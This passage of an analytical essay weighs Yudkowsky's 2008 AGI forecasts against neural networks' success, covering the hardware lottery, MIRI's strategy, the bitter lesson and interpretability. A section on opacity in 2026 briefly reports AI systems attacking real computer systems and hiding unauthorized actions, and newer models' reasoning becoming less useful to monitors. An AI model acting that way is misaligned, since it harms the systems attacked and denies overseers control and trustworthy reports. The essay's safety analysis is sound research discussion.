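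Gwern remembers neural networks as very unimpressive in 2008, which is a good excuse for giving them low odds, but Yudkowsky's defenders need more than that. Explicit theories of intelligence had produced no AGI either, and their most impressive result was an agent that no computer could run. When the evidence for every route is weak, it makes sense to spread the odds widely, so weak evidence can't excuse being very confident in any one route.

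### Graphics cards and the hardware lottery

Neural networks benefited by accident from graphics cards, which companies had developed mainly for video games. Games need the same simple calculations done for huge numbers of points on a screen. Training a neural network also consists mostly of simple calculations that a chip can do in parallel, so the cards suited it very well.

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this kind of accident a *hardware lottery* in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. She pointed out that researchers had the main ingredients of deep networks decades before they had suitable machines. In 2012 Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers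 did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

We can estimate roughly how much difference the accident made. In 2009 graphics cards trained deep belief networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. A factor of 70 is about six doublings, since 2^6 = 64. Without the cards, researchers would have had to wait for ordinary processors to become that much cheaper:

| Computing power per dollar doubles every | Delay | A result like AlexNet arrives around |
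|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 years | 2018 |
| 18 months | 9 years | 2021 |
| 24 months | 12 years | 2024 |

This suggests that the games industry brought deep learning forward by about a decade, though the estimate is rough because somebody might have designed special chips for neural networks sooner. That may be the main reason a forecaster who expected neural networks to succeed in the 2030s got the date wrong.

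The accident does much less to explain why a theory of intelligence didn't come first. Somebody would still have had to find the theory during the extra decade, and there is little sign that anyone was close. The theory-first plan also did not depend on winning a hardware lottery. Yudkowsky thought a 2008 desktop computer was probably fast enough for a well-designed mind. If he was right, researchers already had the hardware they needed. They lacked the design, and cheaper graphics cards did not prevent anyone from finding it.

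Hooker's argument better supports rival methods that needed different hardware. Graphics cards are poor at running programs that branch constantly, as many symbolic programs do. With other chips, researchers might have found a learning method that worked better than today's networks. This would have changed which systems succeeded, but it would not have given people an explicit understanding of them.

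The luck was also partly visible by 2008. In 2004, Oh and Jung, two researchers in South Korea, reported that a neural network for finding text in images ran about 20 times faster with a graphics card. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, software that made it much easier to use its cards for calculations other than graphics. Anyone who noticed these developments had a reason to raise the odds on neural networks a little, but very few people did notice.

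### From AlexNet to GPT-4

Yudkowsky eventually changed his mind about how far neural networks could go, but the early part of this change is poorly documented. One reader who searched his published writing could not work out when or why it happened. The reader remembered a Facebook discussion from around 2015 in which Yudkowsky accepted that the deep learning revolution was evidence, but said deep learning was not the royal road to AGI. By then, AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest and other researchers had rushed to adopt its methods.

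The reader also remembered, less clearly, that Yudkowsky leaned toward symbolic AI. That is hard to reconcile with his 2008 statement that symbolic systems would never become generally intelligent. The reader gave no link to the discussion, so both claims rest on memory alone. Another person had heard somebody who worked at MIRI say that AlphaGo's victory in 2016 surprised Yudkowsky. That recollection is second-hand, so it deserves even less weight.

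The record improves in 2017, when DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson, because the program got better after its builders discarded what people had learned about the game. This was a reasonable point about architecture and content. But the result was also strong evidence for neural networks, and he did not then reconsider what he had written about them in 2008.

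Language models changed his view further. In a 2021 discussion, he credited Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, with predicting that simply adding more layers would produce GPT-2 and GPT-3 rather than stop bringing improvements.

Yudkowsky made his clearest admission of error in March 2023, on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. He said he used to tell people that stacking more transformer layers would not lead all the way to AGI, and that "GPT-4 is past where I thought this paradigm is going to take us". When Fridman asked if his intuition had been wrong, he said yes. He had expected another discovery as important as the transformer before anything looked like general intelligence. Instead, OpenAI had probably used much the same design as GPT-3 with about twenty times more computing power.

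Some of his critics have read this admission too broadly. It concerned how far one kind of network would improve with size, and he did not say that he had once thought all neural networks were hopeless. Still, he now accepted that more computing power could achieve something he had expected to require a new idea.

In a TED talk the same year, he guessed that AI would become smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". In 2011 he had guessed that researchers needed about ten more insights. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because he had also changed his view of what kind of idea might be enough. He based the earlier guess on insights into how minds work, while the transformer made networks easier to train without explaining what they learn.

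Was he too slow? It depends on where he started. Suppose someone in 2008 gives neural networks a 10% chance of leading to the first AGI, which is odds of 1 to 9. AlexNet and AlphaGo might each double the odds, and GPT-3, which in 2020 could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for individually, might multiply them by four:

| After | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
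| AlphaGo, 2016 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 16 to 9 | 64% |

On these numbers, a person could still reasonably doubt in 2015 that deep learning was the way to AGI, so Yudkowsky's Facebook remark, if he made it, was not obviously stubborn. By 2020 the same person should have thought that deep learning probably was the way. Yudkowsky's admission came three years later, in 2023, though he may have revised his private odds earlier.

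### A verdict on each claim

The claim that AGI would come first from explicit understanding was partly a forecasting error. The evidence supported a probability of roughly 30%, and Yudkowsky never gave a number. He feared that careless researchers would reach AGI by default, which suggests that he was not certain of the theory route, so his credence may have been close to 30%. He was too optimistic about how soon a small group could find the theory, and he should have been more cautious after his own 2001 guess failed. Hanson judged this better by asking how many insights the job would take. But most participants in the AGI-09 survey also thought that AGI needed ideas more than money, so the mistake was common.

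The claim that AGI would need little computing power was the clearest error. Moravec and Legg had published figures that estimated the brain's computing power as equivalent to 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. A good desktop computer of 2008 performed about 5 × 10^10. A designer would have had to make a human-level mind 2,000 to 200,000 times as efficient as the brain to run it on that computer. Moravec had already assumed efficient programming when he made the lower estimate.

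Such a gain may be possible. A pocket calculator multiplies faster than any person and does far less computing than a brain. But programs for vision and speech had generally needed faster machines to improve, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had no real numbers to support his guess. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all made better forecasts with evidence that he could have used. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would have taken that desktop almost 13 million years. His narrower claim, that a *well-designed* mind would need little computing power, is untested because nobody has designed one.

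The failure to foresee the success of neural networks was mostly bad luck. If the evidence supported a 40% chance that AGI would come from some learning method, and neural networks accounted for about half of that, then a careful forecaster would have been 80% sure that they were not the way to AGI. An 80% forecast fails one time in five, and this one failed partly because the games industry had paid for chips that happened to suit neural networks. There is also some truth in the defence that later networks needed new designs, and that nobody would have reached GPT-4 just by making a 2008 network wider.

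Yudkowsky still made one mistake about neural networks that he could have avoided without hindsight. He had conceded that artificial evolution would eventually produce intelligence. Training a neural network is a much better guided search than evolution, so he had good reason to think it at least as likely to succeed.

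## Whether safety justified backing an unlikely route

A research route that probably won't produce AGI first can still be worth pursuing if its success would be valuable enough and hardly anyone else is working on it. Yudkowsky favoured building AGI from a theory of intelligence largely because he thought nobody could trust AGI built any other way with great power.

### Why opacity worried Yudkowsky

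In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky told a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They trained it on 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then correctly classified 100 photos it had never seen. But when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photos had all been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky noted that the story may be apocryphal, but said that such failures are a real problem with neural networks.

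Yudkowsky thought the same mistake could be fatal in an AGI. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed in 2001 that machines should learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and have increasing it as their basic motive. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling faces might respond just as strongly to tiny pictures of smiles. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would pass every test. Once it was much smarter than its makers, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

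In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. Reinforcement learning merely separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them, and Yudkowsky made the same separation. Hibbard was right about the terms, but his AI would still need something to recognise happiness. If that part is an opaque network, its makers can't be sure what it has learned to recognise.

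Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) contains a more statistical version of Yudkowsky's argument. He said that after 1,000 successful trials drawn independently from the same barrel, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. This is about right, since Laplace's rule, a standard formula for such cases, puts the chance of failure after n successes and no failures at 1/(n + 2), or 1 in 1,002. But an AI that has become superintelligent no longer comes from the same barrel, so its earlier good behaviour gives much weaker assurance.

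Yudkowsky's remedy was to work as civil engineers do, who can't predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry a 30-ton vehicle but can choose a bridge design that they understand well enough to calculate its strength. He described neural networks as opaque and wrote that they "cannot easily be rendered unopaque". He feared that researchers would accumulate powerful methods that could produce an AGI but not a safe one, and would then have to redo decades of work to build a safe one.

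This is a good argument for wanting to understand an AGI, but understanding it would not solve the whole problem. A proof covers only what somebody thought to state in it, so programmers could prove that an AI will always pursue the goal they wrote down even if that goal is the wrong one.

### The arithmetic of a long shot

The value of safety work on a route depends on how likely that route is to come first and on how much difference the work would make if it did. The numbers here are only illustrative:

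| Safety work on | Chance that the route comes first | Chance that the work makes it safe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit theory | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Learned systems, if the work rarely helps | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Learned systems, if it helps more often | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |

On the figures in the first two rows, someone who thinks learned systems are five times as likely to come first should still work on theory, because that work is twice as valuable. On the figures in the third row, work on learned systems is more valuable. The two are equally valuable if work on learned systems has a 0.4% chance of making them safe, since 50% × 0.4% equals the 0.2% for theory.

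The careful forecaster of 2008 who gave explicit theory 28% and learning 40% would have had a stronger case for theory. The product for theory would then be 0.56%, and safety work on learned systems would need a 1.4% chance of success to match it. But nobody in 2008 could have told a 0.2% chance from a 1.4% chance. The Institute's decision depended mostly on these guesses about what safety research could achieve, and Yudkowsky published much less about them than about the nature of intelligence.

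The table also doesn't justify putting everyone on the better route, because extra researchers usually add less than the first ones. Suppose the first person to work on theory adds 0.10 percentage points to the chance of a safe outcome and the second adds 0.05, while the first person to work on learned systems adds 0.07. Two people on theory add 0.15 points, but one on each route adds 0.17. In 2008 hardly anybody was working on the safety of either kind of AGI, so diminishing returns were a serious reason to divide even a very small staff.

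### What people knew about the chances in 2008

The opacity of neural networks was a familiar complaint by then. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013) quotes the philosopher Blay Whitby, who wrote in 1996 that symbolic AI's safety problems were "as nothing" compared with those of newer approaches such as neural networks and genetic algorithms, which seemed inscrutable almost by definition.

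It was less clear that neural networks had to stay inscrutable. Hinton had shown that one can learn something about a network by running it in reverse, and Yudkowsky himself thought neural networks were in one way easier to analyse than symbolic programs. Hardly anyone had tried to make a general learned system safe, since none existed. With so little experience to go on, a forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of success at either 0.2% or 1%.

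The evidence for the theory route was no better. Engineers had an exact definition of multiplication, so they could prove that a chip multiplied correctly, but nobody had an exact definition of a benevolent goal.

Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that people knew too little to make progress yet. He replied that the necessary knowledge probably existed, scattered across decision theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and several other fields. He concluded that anyone who wanted to use it should start training years in advance. He didn't think a large influx of money would help. If the Gates Foundation offered a hundred million dollars, he wrote, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals to look relevant. He wanted multi-year grants for talented young people who were already interested.

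That was a sensible use of a small budget, but training people to study learned systems would have been just as sensible. His reply shows that preparation could be worthwhile, but not that it should be for a theory.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn there was a good chance that people would develop new tools for thinking about intelligence and AGI design before anyone built an AGI, which would make the Institute's work moot (GiveWell, 2011). This objection applies to all early safety research, including research on neural networks, because the networks of 2008 were very different from today's.

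### How much opacity could a safe design contain?

By 2013 Yudkowsky was willing to accept some opaque parts in a Friendly AI. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, asked whether he would include a visual system that Google might build by statistical learning. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the system formed beliefs but made no decisions. He was much more nervous about learned parts that chose actions, and most of all about any that controlled how the AI changed itself.

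This makes the safety argument more plausible, because a designer would need to understand only the parts that set goals and approve changes. It also makes the choice between theory and learning less of an either/or. If a safe AGI could contain large trained components, research on what they learn would have been useful to the Institute's own plan.

In the same conversation, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, said he thought that the more technical work was done on safety, the later developers could add it. Building it in from the start would need the least technical work but much more outreach, because somebody would have to persuade the people building the AGI. Yudkowsky replied that one might reuse pieces of a large existing AI, but probably could not fit a safe architecture over the whole.

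### Being overtaken

A safe design is useless if somebody else's unsafe AGI has already taken over. Yudkowsky recognized this in the 2006 draft, where he wrote that people need to get Friendly AI right only once, but must do so before anybody builds AI to a lower standard.

The 10% in the example is the chance that explicit theory comes first. It includes cases in which a careless team learns the theory and builds an AGI before the careful team has finished its safety work. If the careful team would win half of those races, the chance of a safe outcome falls to

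10% × 50% × 2% = 0.1%,

which only equals the lower figure for learned systems. Publishing the theory would make this worse by helping the careless team.

Some people hoped to make humans smarter first and have those enhanced humans build Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wouldn't rely on this plan, because it would fail catastrophically if enhancing humans took longer than building AI. His own plan had the same weakness, since it would fail catastrophically if finding a theory of intelligence took longer than building AI without one. He could answer that no other plan offered any safety, but this again assumes that nobody could make a learned system safe.

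Work on theory might also have helped if its results applied to whatever AGI came first. A 0.1% chance that the results would make a learned system safe would add 50% × 0.1%, or 0.05%, to the value of theory. But Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he had never held out much hope of taking a set of results to some random AGI project thirty years later and making its AI safe, so he had little reason to count this benefit.

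Luke Muehlhauser, then the director of MIRI (the Institute's name from 2013), said in that conversation that the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He still defended the Institute's mathematical work as a long shot worth taking. He thought nobody else would do it, and he expected it to attract very able people and produce insights into strategy.

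### Legg's advice to back several teams

Shane Legg, who expected AGI to come from learning algorithms, criticised the Institute's plan in an August 2009 blog post, *Funding safe AGI*. He had the impression that the Institute considered AGI so dangerous that only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system could be safe. He thought "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" was almost certain to fail.

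Legg proposed that the Institute become a kind of venture capital company for AGI. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones. Meanwhile it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. The Institute had already tried this on a small scale in 2008, when it and Ben Goertzel's company Novamente provided the first money for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project.

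Spreading the money would certainly have improved the chance of backing a winner. If each team has an independent 5% chance of building the first AGI, one team gives 5% and five teams give

1 − 0.95^5 = 0.23, or 23%.

But the Institute, unlike an investor who backs several teams, cared very much which one succeeded. A fund that drops slow teams rewards speed, and careful work is often slow. Legg's plan makes sense if safety work can wait until a design exists, but Yudkowsky denied that it could. Legg was not complacent about safety, as his warning about Friendly AI in the talk that Wood reported shows.

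Legg started DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, without waiting for the Institute to take his advice. Google later bought the company, according to Wikipedia's *Shane Legg*. The founders had met Peter Thiel, an early investor who also gave money to the Institute, through the Institute's Singularity Summit. Within a few years DeepMind was one of the most successful AI laboratories in the world.

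DeepMind's success is a poor test of Legg's advice, because it was a single company pursuing its own approach, not a fund that backed rival teams. Its victories in Go and other games show that Legg had chosen a productive way to build capable AI, but the Institute feared that capable AI would arrive before anyone could make it safe. On that view, DeepMind's progress made the problem worse. It also encouraged competition. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they didn't want Google to control AGI.

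The evidence is better for Legg's idea of developing safety methods alongside capable systems. In 2017 he, Amodei, Paul Christiano and others published a method for training an AI from human preferences. People watched pairs of short video clips and from each pair chose the one that came closer to what they wanted. One network learned to predict their choices, and the AI learned to act in ways the network rated highly. From about 900 choices, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which would have been hard to specify in code.

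Developers later used versions of this method to make language models follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The method worked on opaque networks, so safety research on learned systems was not hopeless. But the network that predicts people's choices can be wrong, much as Yudkowsky's smile detector was. The method also made language models better products, which attracted more money to the race.

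The value of Legg's influence on safety also depends on what would have happened without DeepMind. Having founders who worried about safety was probably worth the lost time if other companies would have built similar systems a year or two later, but probably not if DeepMind brought AGI forward by a decade. AlexNet came from a university group in 2012, which suggests that deep learning would have succeeded without DeepMind, but nobody can say how quickly.

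### From proofs to politics

The Institute kept working on theory for about another decade. According to conversation notes published by GiveWell (2011), its visiting fellows were formalising and revising *updateless decision theory*. An agent that follows this theory chooses a policy for how to act in every situation, and does not reconsider the policy as it learns which situation it is in.

The most direct continuation of the 2006 plan was work on an AI that proves its own changes safe. Suppose an AI takes an action only when it can prove the action is safe, and it is designing a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms. It can't examine every action the successor will take, so it needs to prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P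 is true" can already prove P. An AI that could prove its successor trustworthy in this way could therefore prove that every action is safe, including disastrous ones.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published this problem in 2013. A simple way around it is to let each AI trust only successors that reason from weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Christiano was working on a different approach, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and can do so with arbitrarily small error. In 2016 the Institute's researchers published a way to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. Like AIXI, it was an ideal that needed far too much computation to use.

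This was serious mathematics, and it exposed a gap in the idea of an AI that verifies its own changes. But it applies most directly to an AI that reasons by proof, and the large neural networks that came first don't choose their actions by proof.

In November 2018 Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, announced that the Institute would put more effort into new lines of research and keep the results secret by default, so as not to help anyone build dangerous AI. Ten years after Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, MIRI was still looking for a way to avoid opaque networks. One aim of the new research was to replace gradient descent with new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent from the start.

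MIRI did not find one, and in December 2020 it reported that this research had "largely failed", meaning that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the main focus. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would come first. It thought technical alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

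The failure is weak evidence against the original decision, since someone who gave the work a 2% chance of success already expected it to fail. The researchers' loss of hope is stronger evidence, because they knew how much partial progress they had made. They kept much of the later work secret, so outsiders can't judge how close it came to succeeding.

Some of the Institute's ideas did transfer to learned systems. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them at MIRI, published an influential analysis of how training could produce a network with its own goals, different from the one its developers trained it on. Researchers at AI companies now study this problem experimentally. This suggests that the Institute could have contributed more to the safety of learned systems if it had started working on them earlier.

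### Opacity in December 2026

Yudkowsky was right that neural networks would be hard to understand, even for researchers with far more money than the Institute ever had.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and on describing what models are thinking at other levels of detail. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported that a team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. One of Smith's co-authors, János Kramár, also co-wrote the Institute's 2010 paper on how intelligible intelligence is.

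Newer models are also harder to check from the outside. Developers can often catch problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey adds that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to hide unauthorized actions, so investigators increasingly need to know the reasoning behind what a model did.

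Partial understanding has turned out to be more attainable. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate the numbers inside it into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. The company now bases some monitors of its deployed models on tools of this kind, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A monitor that catches a dangerous plan before the model carries it out can still be useful, even if it does not explain the whole network.

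These tools make the 0.2% in the example look too pessimistic, because they let people inspect and influence learned systems in ways that Yudkowsky did not expect to be worth much. No one knows yet whether these methods will be enough for an AI much smarter than its developers. His warning about a change of context applies to them too, because developers have tested their monitors only on the models they have built so far.

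## What the bitter lesson says about choosing research

Richard Sutton, who developed temporal difference learning, discussed seventy years of AI research in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (March 2019). He argued that general methods that exploit computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. If he is right, the prospects for building AGI out of human insight look poor.

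Sutton thinks researchers go wrong because they plan as if their computers will never get faster. On a fixed machine, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But the additions complicate the program and make it harder to use extra computation, so progress levels off. Eventually somebody builds a better program with search or learning, the two kinds of method that Sutton thinks can use almost any amount of computing power.

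Suppose one team writes rules by hand, and its program scores 70 out of 100 on some test, no matter how fast the computer is. Another team has a learning program that scores 50 and gains 4 points each time its computing power doubles. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the learning program will score only 58 at the end of a three-year project, and the team that wrote rules will seem to have chosen better. The two scores are equal after five doublings, which take seven and a half years. After fifteen years the learning program scores 90, but its original funders may have lost interest by then.

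### What a reader could have known in 2008

Sutton gives four examples of this pattern, and only two of them had run their course by the end of 2008.

| Field | Decisive result | Public by the end of 2008? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue beats Kasparov in 1997 | Yes |
| Speech recognition | Statistical methods displace hand-written rules from the 1970s onward | Yes, though deep learning improved on them later |
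| Go | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in 2016 | No, MoGo still needed a nine-stone handicap |
| Computer vision | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest in 2012 | No |

Sutton also chose his examples from fields in which general methods had succeeded. A forecaster would want to know how many fields there were in which these methods had failed, which in 2008 would have included Go and most of vision.

The essay came too late for Yudkowsky, but Sutton (2001) had made a related argument in a note dated 12 November 2001. He complained that AI researchers praised complex systems that worked mainly because of their designers' insight into one problem. He thought a system that people had to tune by hand could not grow beyond what a few programmers can hold in their heads. Two days later, Sutton (2001) added that it is easy to tell a computer that there is a book on the table, but very complicated to describe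 how it could check this by sight and touch.

The next day, Sutton (2001) concluded in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI can maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. His slogan was "Never program anything bigger than your head". One of his examples was chess, where many early programmers wrote rules for what kinds of moves to make in each kind of position. The rules interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair, and these programs soon lost to "brute force" searchers, which can check whether a move is good by looking ahead. By contrast, the staff of a project like Cyc could type in that birds have wings, but the program had no way of checking.

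These notes explain why hand-built knowledge stops growing, but they leave out the falling price of computation, which Moravec had stressed since 1976. Someone who had read both men by 2008 could have put together most of the bitter lesson. Frederick Jelinek, who led speech research at IBM, had made a cruder version of the point when he said that the speech recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist (quoted in a lecture by Rogers, 2026).

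Reading Sutton should not have changed a forecaster's odds much, though. Someone who had already raised the odds on learning because of speech recognition and translation would be counting the same evidence twice by raising them again.

### Does this rule out principled AGI?

Sutton objects to building in knowledge of a particular domain, such as chess positions or the human vocal tract. Yudkowsky didn't want to do this either. His essay *Truly Part of You* starts from a paper by Drew McDermott, an AI researcher who criticised programs that represented happiness by linking a symbol named HAPPINESS to another named STATE-OF-MIND. McDermott suggested replacing such names with meaningless codes like G1073, to see whether the programmer still admired the system. Yudkowsky's test for Cyc is a version of this. Sutton wrote that he wanted AI agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain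 what we have discovered", and Yudkowsky wanted that too.

Both men also wanted an AI to check its own work. Sutton wanted it to compare its beliefs with experience, while Yudkowsky wanted it to prove that changes to its code would preserve its goals.

Sutton and proponents of principled AGI disagree about whether the builders must understand what the system has learned. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. On his view, people need to understand the learning method but not what it learns. The builders of a principled AGI must be able to explain why each part works, or at least, by Yudkowsky's 2013 standard, why every part that chooses actions or changes the AI itself works.

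Sutton's four examples don't settle this disagreement. In them, people who wrote knowledge in by hand lost to people who let a program search or learn. Nobody used a general learning method that produced readable results, so we can't tell whether such a method would have lost too.

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) makes the stronger claim that large language models succeed because they store knowledge nobody can put into rules. It points to expert systems, which programmers built by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. These rules, it argues, captured only the shallowest part of what the specialists knew. If the claim is right, anyone who insists on understanding everything a system has learned will have to give up its most useful abilities. But the failure of expert systems only shows that experts could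 not write down their knowledge in advance. Explaining a trained network afterwards is a different problem and may be easier, because researchers can inspect and alter every weight.

Sutton's idea of verification also works better for beliefs than for goals. An AI that expects to find Leslie in her office can go there and look. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces can accurately check that their number is rising, but this won't reveal that its makers wanted something else. This isn't a mistake on Sutton's part, because he was writing about how to make AI work. But someone can accept everything in his essay and still share Yudkowsky's reason for wanting to understand an AGI.

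### Where the human ingenuity went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that deep learning moves human ingenuity elsewhere rather than eliminating it. People choose the network's layout, decide how to train it, and put knowledge into the labels on its training data.

His best example was the convolutional network, whose designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in an image. We can see how much this helps with a detector that looks at 3 × 3 pixels and so has 9 weights. A convolutional network uses the same 9 weights everywhere. Without this sharing, a network that looked for the same pattern at every position in an image of 224 × 224 pixels would need

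224 × 224 × 9 = 451,584 weights,

and it would have to learn the pattern separately in each place. Sutton knew this, and his essay says that modern vision networks keep convolution and certain kinds of invariance but discard the rest. The two men therefore disagree about how much to build in, and neither offers a way to measure it.

Brooks wanted to build in more knowledge of vision. People correct for the way lighting changes colours, so they know that a stop sign is red. Brooks described a network for self-driving cars that didn't make this correction and mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. His view was reasonable, but results over the next few years went against it. Samuel Albanie had spent months at Oxford designing specialised vision networks. In an essay quoted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), he recalls that in early 2021 a simple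 system trained with radically more computation "obliterated" his approach.

Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks. He wrote that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. At that rate, the learning program that started with 50 points would need a century to catch up with the hand-written one. But developers can also buy more chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, or doubled about every six months. At that rate, the learning program would catch up in two and a half years. Brooks was right that the cost would exclude most universities, but he underestimated how much companies would pay.

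Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made a narrower objection in April 2019. He argued that researchers can let a system find its own patterns when they have plenty of data, but the less data they have, the more of their own knowledge they need to build in. This explains why Go suited learning so well, since a program can generate an almost unlimited number of games by playing against itself. Data on a rare disease is limited by the number of patients who have it.

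The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen made a similar point in his notes on Sutton's essay. He quotes researchers who found that some particle physics calculations were nearly hopeless with standard deep learning but worked once they built in the known symmetries. He also mentions operating systems and pocket calculators, which people still design by understanding the problem. Human understanding had also produced much more progress than faster computers in factoring large whole numbers. These examples suggest that Sutton's pattern is strongest where people can't write down exactly what they know, as with recognising a face.

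Nielsen's best objection is that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no date. Sutton can point to AlphaZero, which learned superhuman chess by playing against itself, without any of the thousands of features that Deep Blue's team had devised. But Nielsen guessed that Deep Blue would have trounced a program built this way in 1997. A handmade rule about how pawns partly block a rook had been critical in Deep Blue's second game against Kasparov. If a learning program starts 20 points behind and computing power doubles every 18 months, the program catches up in seven and a half years if it closes the gap by 4 points per doubling, but needs thirty years at 1 point per doubling. A researcher choosing a method today needs to know which rate is closer to the real one.

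### Sutton's doubts about language models

In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether large language models are an example of his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation, but they also absorb a great deal of human knowledge from the text they train on. He expects them to run out of text and be surpassed by systems that learn from their own experience, which would be another case of methods that rely on computation outperforming methods that rely on human knowledge.

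Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and then train it further by trial and error. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge had always turned out badly in practice, because people get locked into that approach. He also thought that a language model has no real goal, and that it has no way to find out from ordinary conversation which answer was right.

Developers have since done much of what Patel suggested, and the resulting models write software and prove theorems. Their success is good evidence against Sutton's claim that language models are the wrong place to start. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he now accepts that systems such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can make true discoveries because they can test what they produce. He still objects that today's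 networks don't keep learning reliably from experience.

If even Sutton can't say whether language models fit the bitter lesson, the lesson is too vague to test as it stands. Someone could credit computation if the models succeed and blame their reliance on human knowledge if they fail, so either result would confirm the lesson. In the interview, Sutton made the weaker claim that the lesson is an observation about one seventy-year period and need not apply to the next seventy.

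### Measuring computation against ideas

A blog post, *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020), argues that most progress came from inventing new structures that could use more computation. It says that no practical amount of computing power would let a plain multilayer network from the 1990s classify the photographs in ImageNet. One way to examine the claim about progress is to run old and new programs on both old and new machines.

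Paul Christiano reported such a test for chess in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The program Fritz won the world computer championship in 1995. A modern program could have won it with about a fiftieth of the computation, while modern hardware provides well over 1,000 times as much computation for the same money. By this measure, hardware improved much more than software. But software improved more if the target is the level of play that programs had reached by 2015, because almost no amount of extra hardware would bring Fritz up to that level.

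Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. They also collected results from other fields:

| Comparison | Gain from better software | Gain from more or faster hardware |
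|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1995 standard of play | about 50-fold | well over 1,000-fold |
| Language models, 2014–2023 | about 22,000-fold | about 1,000,000-fold |
| Linear programming (planning problems), 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 20-fold |
| The same, when some answers must be whole numbers | 50-fold | 20-fold |

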